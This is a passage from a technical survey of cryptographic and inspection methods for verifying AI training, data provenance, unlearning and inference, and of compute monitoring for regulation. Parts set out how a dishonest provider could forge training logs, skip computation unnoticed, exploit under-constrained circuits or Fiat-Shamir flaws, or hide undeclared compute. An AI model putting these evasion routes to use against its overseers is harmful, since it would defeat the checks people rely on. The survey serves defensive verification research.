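1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers a private description of the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
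2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. A device on the network cables, preferably one that the auditor owns, separately hashes the data that passes between servers. Without this independent record, the trainer could commit to an invented run while its GPUs did something else.
3. The auditor signs the finished record and reveals the seed, which selects the steps and values to check.
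4. The trainer reruns the selected parts and proves that the sampled values match the commitments and follow from the declared operations.

The proof breaks each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and checks the multiplication, addition and rounding with integer equations. This takes about 90 constraints per multiply-and-add. Freivalds' test would save most of this work, but it can reject honest results because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. The verifier instead samples 4,605 entries of each matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the sample misses all of them with probability 10^-20, but a single wrong entry among 33.5 million would almost always go undetected.

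Even with this sampling, a proof of one full step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000.

| Status | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Proved, once somebody builds the system | The sampled values match the commitments and follow from the declared operations |
| Sampled | Training steps, layers and individual values |
| Assumed | The network device is honest, and the auditor can match its record to the model's values |
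| Measured | Making training exactly repeatable slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2% on eight H100s |
| Estimated | Hashing adds 0.5 to 1.5%, and proofs add about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget |

The estimate for proofs covers 10 full steps and about 10,600 smaller checks, most of a single operation. That much proving would catch a run that was wrong throughout, but it gives weak protection against a few altered steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' main security calculation assumes 1,000 sampled steps. A sample that size would miss a run with 1% bad steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Proving all 1,000 in full would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. Even then, a single bad step in a run of 100,000 would have only a 1% chance of being sampled.

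If the auditor samples steps from the whole run after it ends, the trainer must also be able to recover the weights at any step. One copy of the weights takes 810 GB, so storing 100,000 copies would take 81 PB. The trainer could instead replay steps from occasional checkpoints, or the auditor could issue challenges during training, while recent copies still exist. The storage estimate assumes the trainer keeps the weights from only the most recent 100 steps, which take 81 TB.

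The determinism measurements leave out tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer across the GPUs in one server. Existing settings that make it repeatable reduce communication speed by 64 to 89%, and the network device cannot monitor this traffic. The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. A run of this size would probably contain at least 100 undetected hardware errors, which could make an honest trainer fail verification.

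Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable prototype would take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. Nobody has yet proved a full backward pass of a language model in native floating-point arithmetic. The team considers this the riskiest part of the plan, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Their first target is a transformer with one million parameters.

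## Proofs about training data: provenance, exclusion and deletion

People who ask about a model's training data usually want evidence for one of three claims:

- The company trained the model on this data. A hospital, for example, may require a medical model to learn from its approved records.
- The company did not train the model on that item, such as a novel or the questions of a public test.
- The company has removed an item's influence from a model that had learned from it. European data-protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, and researchers call its removal from trained models machine unlearning.

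A company can commit to a list of its training data just as it commits to weights. By itself, the commitment only lets the company prove whether an item is on the list. To show that it trained on the listed data, the company must also prove that training used that data. To show that it did not train on an item missing from the list, it must prove that training used nothing outside the list. Removing an item's influence from a trained model changes the weights, so a company that claims to have done this must also provide evidence of how it changed them.

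### Membership and non-membership proofs

To prove that an item is on the list, the company opens the item's leaf in a Merkle tree. To prove that an item is absent, it needs a tree with sorted leaves. Suppose that four documents have the hashes 12, 35, 58 and 90, which are unrealistically short. The company puts them in the tree in this order and publishes the root. An author asks about a text with the hash 41:

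1. The company opens leaves 2 and 3, which contain 35 and 58.
2. The author checks both paths against the root. The order in which the hashes combine also shows that the two leaves are adjacent.
3. In a sorted list, 41 would have to stand between 35 and 58. Nothing stands between them, so 41 is not on the list.

This works only if the list is sorted. If the company had committed to 35, 58, 41 and 90 in that order, it could open the first two leaves and deny having 41. It must prove once that every leaf is larger than the one before, or let an auditor check this. With a billion documents, the two paths contain 60 hashes, or about 1.9 kB. The author learns the hashes of two other documents unless the company instead proves in zero knowledge that the opening is valid.

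### What a list can leave out

A company that trained on a pirated novel can leave it off its list of training data and then give a valid proof that the list doesn't contain the novel. A proof of the gradient steps closes much of this gap, but only if the starting weights are random numbers that the company could not choose. Otherwise the company could start from a model already trained on the novel.

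A proof of training can leave open whether a different dataset would produce the same model. For example, *ZKBoost* (2026) describes proofs of training for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Its definition of soundness requires only that the prover know a dataset from which the training procedure produces the model.

Changing one comma in a text changes its hash completely, so a non-membership proof for a novel doesn't exclude another edition, a translation, a web page that quotes whole chapters, or text that another model wrote after training on the novel. An auditor could ask for a similarity search over the committed data, which a system like ZkAudit could prove, but someone would have to set the similarity threshold. The training record that Liu and Sharma propose includes a rolling hash, which lets a verifier search for fragments of a text and find exact quotations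 but not paraphrases.

### Testing a training transcript

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes tests that use less computation to check whether a model was trained on its declared dataset. The paper calls this goal proof-of-training-data. It is stricter than proof-of-learning, which only requires that faking a training record take more computation than training. A company that wants to hide its data may be willing to use more computation than that, so proof-of-training-data should withstand any feasible amount. The tests are heuristics without a security proof, and they require a verifier whom the company trusts with its data and weights.

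The company first hashes the dataset together with a short random number. The hash determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of a document produces an entirely different order, so the company cannot swap documents later and keep the rest of the record. After training, the company gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

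The main test works because a model temporarily memorizes the text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure the memorization of a text as the average loss on held-out texts minus the loss on that text. For example, if the average held-out loss is 3.20 at one checkpoint and 3.18 at the next, while the loss on a text used between them falls from 3.22 to 3.05, the memorization of that text rises from −0.02 to 0.13. On average, memorization of a segment of the data was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, and then faded. The verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint fits the data declared for it, and needs only 1% of the texts to do so.

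The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much data the company skipped. The verifier sets a threshold at the increase in memorization that 10% of the held-out texts fall below. If the company had skipped a whole segment, about 10% of that segment's texts would also fall below the threshold. If only 4% do, the company skipped at most about 40% of the segment.

These tests take about 1.3% of the computation used for training. The verifier then retrains any segments that look suspicious and a few random ones. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments, so each retrained segment adds 5.6%. Choi and colleagues also found the memorization effect in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training.

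| What a dishonest company does | Result |
|---|---|
| Joins two training runs to hide the data used early in the second | Caught: the weights jump, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Invents checkpoints between the two runs to hide the jump | Caught: the invented checkpoints have not memorized their declared data |
| Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The memorization test flags the segment, and retraining can confirm it |
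| Adds 50% more web text, or 5% of program code, to one segment | The memorization test misses it, but an unusual change in the weights flags the segment and retraining confirms it |
| Adds a modest amount of data to a few segments | Not caught |
| Makes small direct changes to the weights, for example to plant a backdoor | Not caught |

Memorization tests miss added data because the verifier cannot test texts it doesn't know about. A copyright dispute may concern a single book, and Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect such violations. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist before training starts.

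Liu and Sharma's system clearly outperformed Choi and colleagues' statistical tests at catching added data because it replays a random 1% of the steps while training continues. In tests, it almost always detected added, removed and replaced data when the amount was large enough for an effective poisoning attack, in which someone plants harmful training examples. But it would catch a document hidden in a single step only 1% of the time.

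### Forgeability

A company that receives a deletion request could present, as evidence of deletion, a training log in which the record never appears. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the company may be able to write such a log without retraining. A basic training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. In a model with one weight, a batch with the gradients 4 and 6 has the same average as a batch with 3 and 7. If the record to be deleted has the gradient 4, the company can log the batch with 3 and 7 instead and leave every checkpoint unchanged.

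In a real model, the averages have to match for every weight at once. Large batches make this easier, because their averages vary less. Thudi and colleagues show that the average gradient of b random examples is further than ε from the overall mean with probability at most

σ²/(bε²),

where σ² is the total variance of the individual gradients. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two large batches therefore tend to produce nearly the same update even if they have no example in common.

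The attack draws many random batches from the remaining data and keeps the one whose update comes closest to the logged update. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000, the weights after the forged step differed from the logged weights by about 10^-6. The company has an advantage over the thief in proof-of-learning, because it already has a genuine log and needs to replace only the steps that used the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor a log can prove deletion, because the same weights could result from training with or without the record.

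Teodora Baluta and colleagues reply that a forgery must reproduce an update exactly, not approximately. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which a verifier can rule out an exact forgery of a training step by checking its checkpoint. The conditions held at every checkpoint in the experiments, including some that the earlier method would have classed as forgeable. Small errors also grew during training into clear differences between the final models. In a talk with the same title, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes over copyrighted training data.

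The reply works only if the verifier can demand an exact match. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) tested when this is realistic. With deterministic software, replaying a step of a digit classifier on the same type of GPU gave no error, but replaying it on another type gave an error of about 10^-6, so a verifier with different hardware has to allow for a small error.

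Even with a tolerance, most known forgeries fail. When the attack replaced a whole batch, its errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two number formats and 100 times in BF16. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reports theoretical results that agree with this. The exception is a forgery that replaces one example in a batch of 100 in BF16. Its error was sometimes no larger than honest rounding error, which matters because a deletion request often concerns just one record. The company would still have to forge every step that used the record, and the errors varied widely during training.

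A forger could also invent examples instead of choosing existing ones. Suliman and colleagues find that infinitely many invented batches may give exactly the same gradient, but they conjecture that finding one with permitted values, such as whole-number pixels from 0 to 255, is computationally infeasible. Choi and colleagues' fixed data order is another defence, because the order in the altered log would no longer match the order required for a dataset without the record.

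### Proving that a deletion procedure ran

Since the weights alone cannot prove deletion, Thudi and colleagues argue that a company can only prove that it carried out a particular unlearning procedure. The clearest procedure is to retrain without the item, and a proof of it would have four parts:

1. The company shows that the item is on the committed list of the old model's data.
2. It commits to a new list and proves that this is the old list without the item.
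3. It proves that training on the new list, from permitted starting weights, produced the new weights.
4. It proves later answers against the commitment to the new weights, so that clients can tell that it no longer uses the old ones.

The third part requires a complete proof of training. A method called SISA reduces the work by splitting the data into separate subsets, training a model on each and combining the models' answers. With 20 equal subsets, the company would need to redo and prove only one twentieth of the training.

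Other methods adjust the weights directly. Amnesiac machine learning, for example, records the update from each batch and later subtracts the updates from batches that contained the deleted item. This takes little computation, but the item also affected later updates, because the company calculated them from weights that the item had already changed. A proof that the company subtracted the recorded updates correctly would therefore not show that the item's influence is gone.

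*zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge framework for verifiable unlearning that is also meant to resist forging. It defines a successful forgery as finding a batch that omits the deleted items but has a gradient within ε of the original batch's gradient, even if the two batches differ in size. Resistance to forging doesn't remove near-copies of the deleted items. If the remaining training data includes a page that quotes deleted text, the model may still reproduce that text even though the company can prove every step.

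### Why membership inference is weak evidence

An author with access only to the finished model can try membership inference, which estimates from the model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. One method, Min-K%, is based on the tokens in the text to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. A text that was not in the training data is more likely to contain some tokens with very low probabilities.

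Such tests give probabilities, and their results can mislead when few of the candidate texts were in the training set. Suppose a test flags 60% of the texts in the training set and 5% of all others. If 100 of 10,000 candidate texts were in the training set, it flags 60 of these and 495 of the rest, so only 11% of the flagged texts were training data. The 5% rate is also hard to establish for a real model, because it requires texts that are known to be absent from the training set but are otherwise similar to those in it. A test may flag a famous passage only because many other pages quote it. Choi and colleagues' verifier has better evidence, since it can compare the checkpoints from just before and just after the model was supposedly trained on a text.

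*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) shows how a provider can prove the result of a Min-K% test in zero knowledge, so that outsiders learn the decision but not the score or the weights. The proof guarantees that the provider did the calculation correctly, but the decision indicates only whether the model is likely to have trained on the text.

### Signed datasets and ZKPROV

A signature can show where a dataset came from. In ZKPROV, a system by Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), an authority such as a hospital puts its records in a tree and signs the root together with a description of the data. The provider fine-tunes a base model and commits to the change in its weights, ΔW. With each answer, it proves four things without revealing the data or the weights:

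- The authority signed the description of the dataset.
- For each layer, the provider correctly multiplied ΔW by a vector v, entry by entry, and added up the results. The vector comes from random values in the commitments to the description and the signature.
- ΔW is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base weights.
- A hash links the description to the prompt and the answer.

Proving all this for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B took 1.45 seconds on a laptop, and verification took 1.06 seconds. Namazi and colleagues present the result as evidence that the model trained on the signed data, but none of the four statements involves a training step. Suppose honest training gives ΔW = (3, −1) and v = (2, 5), so the sum is 6 − 5 = 1. A provider that trained on other records might get ΔW = (0, 4) and a sum of 20. It can prove this sum just as easily and attach the hospital's valid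 signature. The formal definition of soundness covers only proofs that use a description the authority never signed, so it does not exclude this case. The hash also doesn't show that the model produced the answer.

The signature still lets a verifier trust the origin of data it cannot see. To connect that data to the model, the provider would have to prove the training itself. The experiment used 800 training examples three times each. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving those 2,400 updates one at a time would take roughly three to seven days on one GPU, not counting the time for commitments.

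## What a valid proof leaves unproved

A valid proof shows that the prover holds values satisfying a fixed set of equations for a given commitment, prompt and answer. ZKPROV's proofs do this, but none of their equations describes a training step. To conclude that the advertised model wrote an answer, a client must also trust that the equations describe the model's computation and that nobody can forge a proof. Even then, the client may need to know something other than which model wrote the answer.

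### Equations that allow too much

An under-constrained circuit is a set of equations that wrong values can also satisfy. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) includes a small circuit that multiplies a constant c by the square root of x. The prover supplies the root s, and the circuit checks that s² = x and y = c·s. Modulo 17, with x = 9 and c = 2, the expected root is 3 and the result is 6. But 14 is also a root, because 14² = 196, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 17. With s = 14, y is 28, or 11 modulo 17, so the prover can choose between two results. A range check that limits s to the numbers from 0 to 8 would rule out 14.

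If a developer forgot the equation s² = x, the prover could get any result accepted. Ordinary tests would not reveal the mistake, because an honest prover's program would still compute the right root.

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems from 2018 to 2024, mostly from security audits. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of those were missing constraints. The most common causes of the circuit vulnerabilities were errors in translating a program's logic into equations (34 cases) and missing limits on inputs (25). Of all 141 vulnerabilities, 124 affected soundness and only 3 affected zero knowledge.

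These numbers record where auditors found problems and don't measure how often circuits are faulty. Most of the systems serve blockchains, and many of the reports did not include a working exploit. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack, but an attack on a system that hides its data could go unnoticed. Neural networks rely heavily on rounding and range checks, where such mistakes are easy to make, as Solberg's wrap-around forgery showed. For Sable, Solberg proves that the equations for each step have exactly one solution, which rules out missing constraints in the design but not in the code.

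Song deliberately leaves one gap in FlashProve-Next, which checks each block of computation against its recorded inputs. In an 80-layer model, a provider could record zeros for the earlier text from layer 6 onward, and the later layers would process these zeros correctly and so pass the checks. Song estimates that the provider could skip 92% of the computation on the earlier text this way, while the checks would count only about 4% of the computation as wrong, far below the default limit of 50%. Song considers the trick too exotic to justify a resource-intensive defence. Nobody has measured how much it would damage the answers.

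### Paper, protocol and code

Pogorelec reports that Anthropic refuses to promise that either FlashProve's code or the paper matches the Lean protocol. Lean does guarantee that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The only evidence for the fast verifier is that it agrees with the slow one on test proofs, and an attacker would look for a proof on which the two differ. A client can avoid this risk by running the slow verifier.

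Somebody still has to read the theorem and decide whether it expresses the right claim. A theorem that every accepted answer comes from some model would be easy to prove and useless to a client. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post on AI-assisted cryptanalysis, says that Lean proofs in general depend heavily on how people formulate the theorem, and that checking the formulation often takes an expert.

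No part of FlashProve's prover has been formally verified. An error there cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement, so it poses little risk to clients. The risk to the provider is greater, because the prover generates the random values that hide the weights.

### Challenges that a prover can predict

The Fiat-Shamir transform fails if developers leave something out of the hash. In the earlier matrix product test, a program that hashed A and B but not the claimed product C would let the prover know r before choosing C. With r = 3, the second row of C passes if its first entry plus three times its second equals 6 modulo 17. Both the true row, (9, 16), and the false row (0, 2) pass. Chaliasos and colleagues attribute a group of Fiat-Shamir errors known as Frozen Heart to incomplete descriptions in the original papers on the proof systems.

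Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found an attack that works even if the program hashes everything it should. The Fiat-Shamir transform is provably sound when the hash is a perfectly random function. Researchers already knew of protocols that fail with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. The new attack applies to a standard proof system based on GKR. It exploits the fact that a real hash function is a program, which a circuit can also run. In simplified form, it goes as follows:

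1. The attacker writes a circuit that computes from its own input the challenge r that the verifier will use.
2. The circuit outputs the pair (r, r − 1), but the attacker claims that the output is (0, 0).
3. The verifier compares the two pairs through their multilinear extensions at r. The extension of (a, b) is (1 − r)a + rb. For the real output, this is (1 − r)r + r(r − 1) = 0, the same as for the false one.
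4. The attacker completes the rest of the proof honestly, and the verifier accepts.

Khovratovich and colleagues also show that an attacker can rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same function but permits a proof of a false output. Testing what a circuit computes therefore doesn't rule out the attack.

The attacker needs some influence over how the circuit is built. In a proof of inference, the verifier can insist on a published circuit for the model's architecture, which does not need to compute the proof's own challenges. Recursive proofs are different because they prove that a verifier ran, and a verifier computes these challenges by hashing. Developers of recursive proofs have to make sure that the prover cannot choose or alter the program.

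Opinions differ on how much the result matters in practice. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a security blog post, says the situations attacked are still highly contrived and expects no real-world attacks to follow. *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) stresses that proofs in idealised models can create confidence in schemes that are insecure in reality. The first view seems more accurate for a published inference circuit.

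### Refuted conjectures about error-correcting codes

The size of a hash-based proof depends largely on how many positions the verifier opens. The verifier checks whether the prover's lists, such as f and g, are close to proper encodings by testing a random combination of them, f + z·g, which saves work. This relies on a principle called a proximity gap, which Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025) describe in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*. If enough of the combinations are close to a proper encoding, then f and g are both close to one.

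The principle holds only up to some distance from a proper encoding. If that distance is larger, a false list must contain more wrong positions, so the verifier has to open fewer. If a share δ of the positions is wrong, n random openings all miss them with probability (1 − δ)^n. The table applies this formula to a code that, like Sable's, doubles the length of the data.

| Distance up to which the principle holds | Status | Share of wrong positions | Openings needed for an error of 2^-100 |
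|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-decoding radius | Proved | 25% | 241 |
| Johnson bound | Proved | 29% | 200 |
| Capacity | Conjectured, now refuted | 50% | 100 |

Relying on the conjecture thus halved the number of openings. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, developers used it to set the parameters of hash-based SNARKs. In November 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several versions of the conjecture used to support systems based on FRI and on three related tests. zkSecurity lists two other papers from the same period that disprove it. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) then gave a simple counterexample for codes over multiplicative subgroups of prime fields, the kind that Sable uses.

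Their counterexample lies close to capacity and does not give anyone a way to forge proofs. The podcast Zero Knowledge describes the new results as a slight loss of conjectured security. A system that relied on the conjecture can open more positions, which makes its proofs longer. It could also switch to a different code, since *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves that a variant of the Reed-Solomon code reaches capacity.

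Sable never depended on the conjecture. At the Johnson bound, its 153 openings provide about 76 bits of security. A proof of work adds 30 more by forcing the prover to compute about a billion hashes per attempt. Solberg's full analysis gives 103 bits.

### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2026) had said two days earlier that it remained confident in those standards.

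Elliptic curves are the most obvious candidates for having been broken or weakened, but the public evidence is indirect. It comes from an advisory in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems, including most elliptic curves and pairing-based cryptography, which KZG commitments use. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already preferred the same alternatives, so the list might look the same without any new attack. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) adds that an algorithm can be secure even if the NSA does not recommend it.

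If Valsorda is right, zkLLM and zkGPT are at risk of the same forged openings that a quantum computer would make possible, because their fields come from curves of about this size. Proofs made before the attack existed would still be good evidence if a trusted timestamp showed their age. But Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exact discovery dates, and others may have found the same weaknesses earlier, so a verifier cannot tell which proofs are old enough.

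FlashProve and Sable use hashes instead of elliptic curves. One of NIST's post-quantum standards is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, so the announcement is mildly reassuring about hashes in general, but it does not mention BLAKE2b or BLAKE3, which these two systems use. A client may still depend on elliptic curves without noticing. If an auditor publishes the model's commitment with an elliptic-curve signature, an attacker who can forge that signature can give the client a commitment to another model, and every proof for that model will pass.

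### True statements that do not settle the question

Even a perfect proof system would prove only where an answer came from. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the provider can prove that the model gave that answer as easily as it could for the correct one. A proof can also show that an answer came from a model that passed a safety test, but the test may have missed the behaviour that matters. Proofs about test scores and training data have the same limit. A provider can inflate a score by training on the test questions, and a list of training data may be incomplete.

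Song notes that FlashProve-Next's guarantee also doesn't cover whether what an external tool returned is true, or whether a model cut its own reasoning short. The proof shows that the provider holds a suitable record of the computation, but not which machine did the work. The provider could have produced that record afterwards, though this would take at least as much computation as honest inference.

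A proof about a single answer cannot show that no other copy of the model was running. A company could provide a proof for every answer it gives the public and still use the same weights elsewhere, without safeguards or proofs. To detect this, somebody would have to account for the company's hardware.

### Refusals that reveal secrets

Rounding differences can leave a provider unable to prove an honest answer. Whether this happens depends on hidden values, so a client can learn something about them from each failure. Suppose a client wants to know which of two hidden prompts a provider uses. With the first, a certain request fails once in 1,000 attempts, and with the second it never fails. If the provider uses the first prompt, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 attempts. Song shows that a client can distinguish secrets this way, given enough requests, whenever the failure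 rate is above zero and depends on hidden values.

FlashProve-Next avoids most such failures by accepting differences within the rounding bounds. That tolerance also lets a provider skip attention to tokens with almost no weight, so the protection against leaks weakens soundness. Song also requires that a proof's size and arrival time not depend on secrets, and that the provider publish its rules for refusing requests and a log of outages. Without such rules, a provider could refuse any inconvenient request and call the refusal a technical failure.

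### What a narrow statement still rules out

Suppose a customer loses money after following a chatbot's advice and sues the provider. Without a proof, the provider can suggest that the customer edited the text, and the customer can suspect that a cheaper model wrote it. A valid proof of the whole reply, checked against a commitment from an independent source, rules out both. The court can then focus on whether the advice was negligent, which the proof can't establish because nobody knows how to express negligence as equations.

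The same proof blocks most of the money-saving substitutions that Song lists, such as a smaller model or a changed system prompt. A client's nonce prevents the provider from replaying a stored answer. Today, a provider can make any of these changes by editing a server setting. With proofs, it would have to find a flaw in the equations, the code or the cryptography, and because the circuits and verifiers are published, others could find the flaw first.

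## Use in regulation and international agreements

Customers, regulators and foreign governments would use proofs to check different claims, and none of them could rely on a proof alone.

| Who checks | Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | The advertised model wrote this answer | A proof of inference against a published commitment | An independent source for the commitment, and proofs cheap enough for everyday use |
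| An evaluator or regulator | The model in service is the one that passed the tests | Proofs against one commitment, during the tests and afterwards | A duty to register the commitment and answer random challenges |
| A regulator | A company's chips serve only approved models | Proofs for a random sample of the company's answers | A record of all the other work the chips did |
| A regulator or a foreign state | A training run stayed within an agreed limit | A proof of training, or a training record that inspectors partly replay | A proof system that works at this scale, and evidence that no other run took place |

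Proofs of inference already work for large models, so the main thing customers and regulators still lack is institutions, such as a register of commitments. Developers also have their own reason to adopt these proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that they would help a company detect insiders who tamper with its model.

### Legal thresholds

Rules for the most powerful models often apply above a certain amount of training computation. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 floating-point operations for models with "systemic risk". A US executive order used 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, exceeds only the European threshold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that both rules relied on developers to report their own figures. Since August 2026, the European Commission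 has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, but tests of a finished model do not show how many operations were used to train it.

A proposed proof of training could replace the developer's self-reported figure for training compute. The developer would commit to a maximum number of operations before training, and the proofs would carry a running total and show that it had not exceeded the maximum. If the maximum were 10^25 operations and each step took 4 × 10^20, the developer could not make a valid proof for any step after the 25,000th. The same method could show that a run included no reinforcement learning, or that a public filter flagged less than a given share of the training data.

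Some work on technical standards also refers to evidence about inference. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document without official status), cites a proposal for "attested inference receipts" among the building blocks for protecting models from copying. These receipts come from work on trusted hardware, not zero-knowledge proofs.

### Shavit's scheme for monitoring large training runs

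A limit on training is of little use if a developer can exceed it unnoticed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to detect large training runs that break agreed rules:

1. An international registry records who owns each specialised AI chip, starting at the factory.
2. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it, copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage, and keeps a hash of them. With a fixed schedule, the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.
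3. Inspectors draw chips at random from the registry, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For every hash, the developer provides hashes of a training transcript that accounts for those weights.
5. On an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, the developer loads the real transcript. The computers replay parts of it and check whether the run followed the rules. The inspectors see only the result.

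Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations and a developer owns 100,000 H100 chips. A snapshot from before the run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore aims to catch runs of at least twice the limit. If the second half of such a run took a month, it would occupy about 3,900 chips at full speed, or 3.9% of the total. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run would hold at least one from that month. Inspecting one randomly chosen chip would therefore expose the run with probability 3.7%, and inspecting 62 a month would give a 90% chance of catching it.

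Shavit assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast. Catching a run of this size would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors who each check 1,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Smaller runs would take many more inspections. With ten million H100s, catching a run the size of GPT-3's (3 × 10^23 operations) would take 2.4 million a year.

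The registry and the inspections establish which chips exist and which weights they held. Only the transcript can show how the weights were produced, so this part depends on proofs of training. Shavit left transcript verification as an open problem and considered it harder than proof-of-learning, partly because the developer knows the genuine transcript. Choi and colleagues later developed memorization tests that catch many false transcripts but have no security proof. Replaying all the training would be more reliable, but they point out that a government would then need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

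A developer could also declare one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed.

The scheme has other gaps. Owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The same chips also run other software, such as climate models, and nobody can reliably tell that work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt. The scheme also cannot stop anyone from copying the weights once a forbidden run has produced them.

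### Undeclared computation

A proof covers only the computation that the prover declares. A developer could prove that one training run followed every rule while conducting a second, undeclared run in another building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking declared uses of AI chips from showing that there are no undeclared ones. The paper considers only uses of thousands of chips for several months.

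At a known data centre, inspectors can compare the available computing time with the time the declared jobs account for. Suppose a site's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the declared jobs account for 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 would keep about 970 chips busy all month. The operator may say that these chips were idle, which power meters could test. But an operator could also claim that its declared jobs ran less efficiently than they did and use the time saved for something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a job could have run as a problem that still needs research.

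Meters do not help at a data centre that inspectors do not know about, and finding such a site takes chip registries, satellite images, intelligence work or whistleblowers. A registry is made more practical by the small number of factories that can make chips of the required kind, which Shavit counted in 2023 as fewer than two dozen. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) also notes that only a few companies have the most computing power, and lists the amount and location of computing resources among the things that states could verify now or soon.

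### Verifying a slower pace of development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines possible legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI systems may improve AI. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. Constantin suggests that regulators could use them to check that a provider's chips are serving approved models.

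Proofs about a model's answers could help verify pacing only indirectly, because pacing restricts research and training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work and publish how they divide it. In its example, pacing reduces the share of a company's computing power used for research on new capabilities from 66% to 20%, and 51% then goes to serving customers. Proofs for a random sample of the logged answers could support the 51% figure by showing that an approved model produced them.

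A proof of inference does not show what an answer was for. A model generates answers for its own reinforcement learning with the same forward passes it uses to answer customers, so a company could log the training answers as customer service and still produce a valid proof for each one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the claim that certain computers do only inference and no training as an example of what the two countries might want to check. Proofs of inference cannot establish this either, because they don't cover what else the computers did.

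Dean and Larsen consider basic logging too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that further audits could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all computing power, a company with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 6,000. At full speed, those 6,000 could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in a month, more than the EU's threshold.

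### Trusted hardware, secure facilities and inspection

Governments could also check declared computation without cryptographic proofs of the computation itself. Some of the cost and readiness entries below are targets or estimates.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What stays secret | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography, the checking program and the source of the commitment | Weights and data | 72 to 94 times ordinary serving for each proved answer; an estimated 2 to 10% of training costs | Prototypes for inference; about three years away for training |
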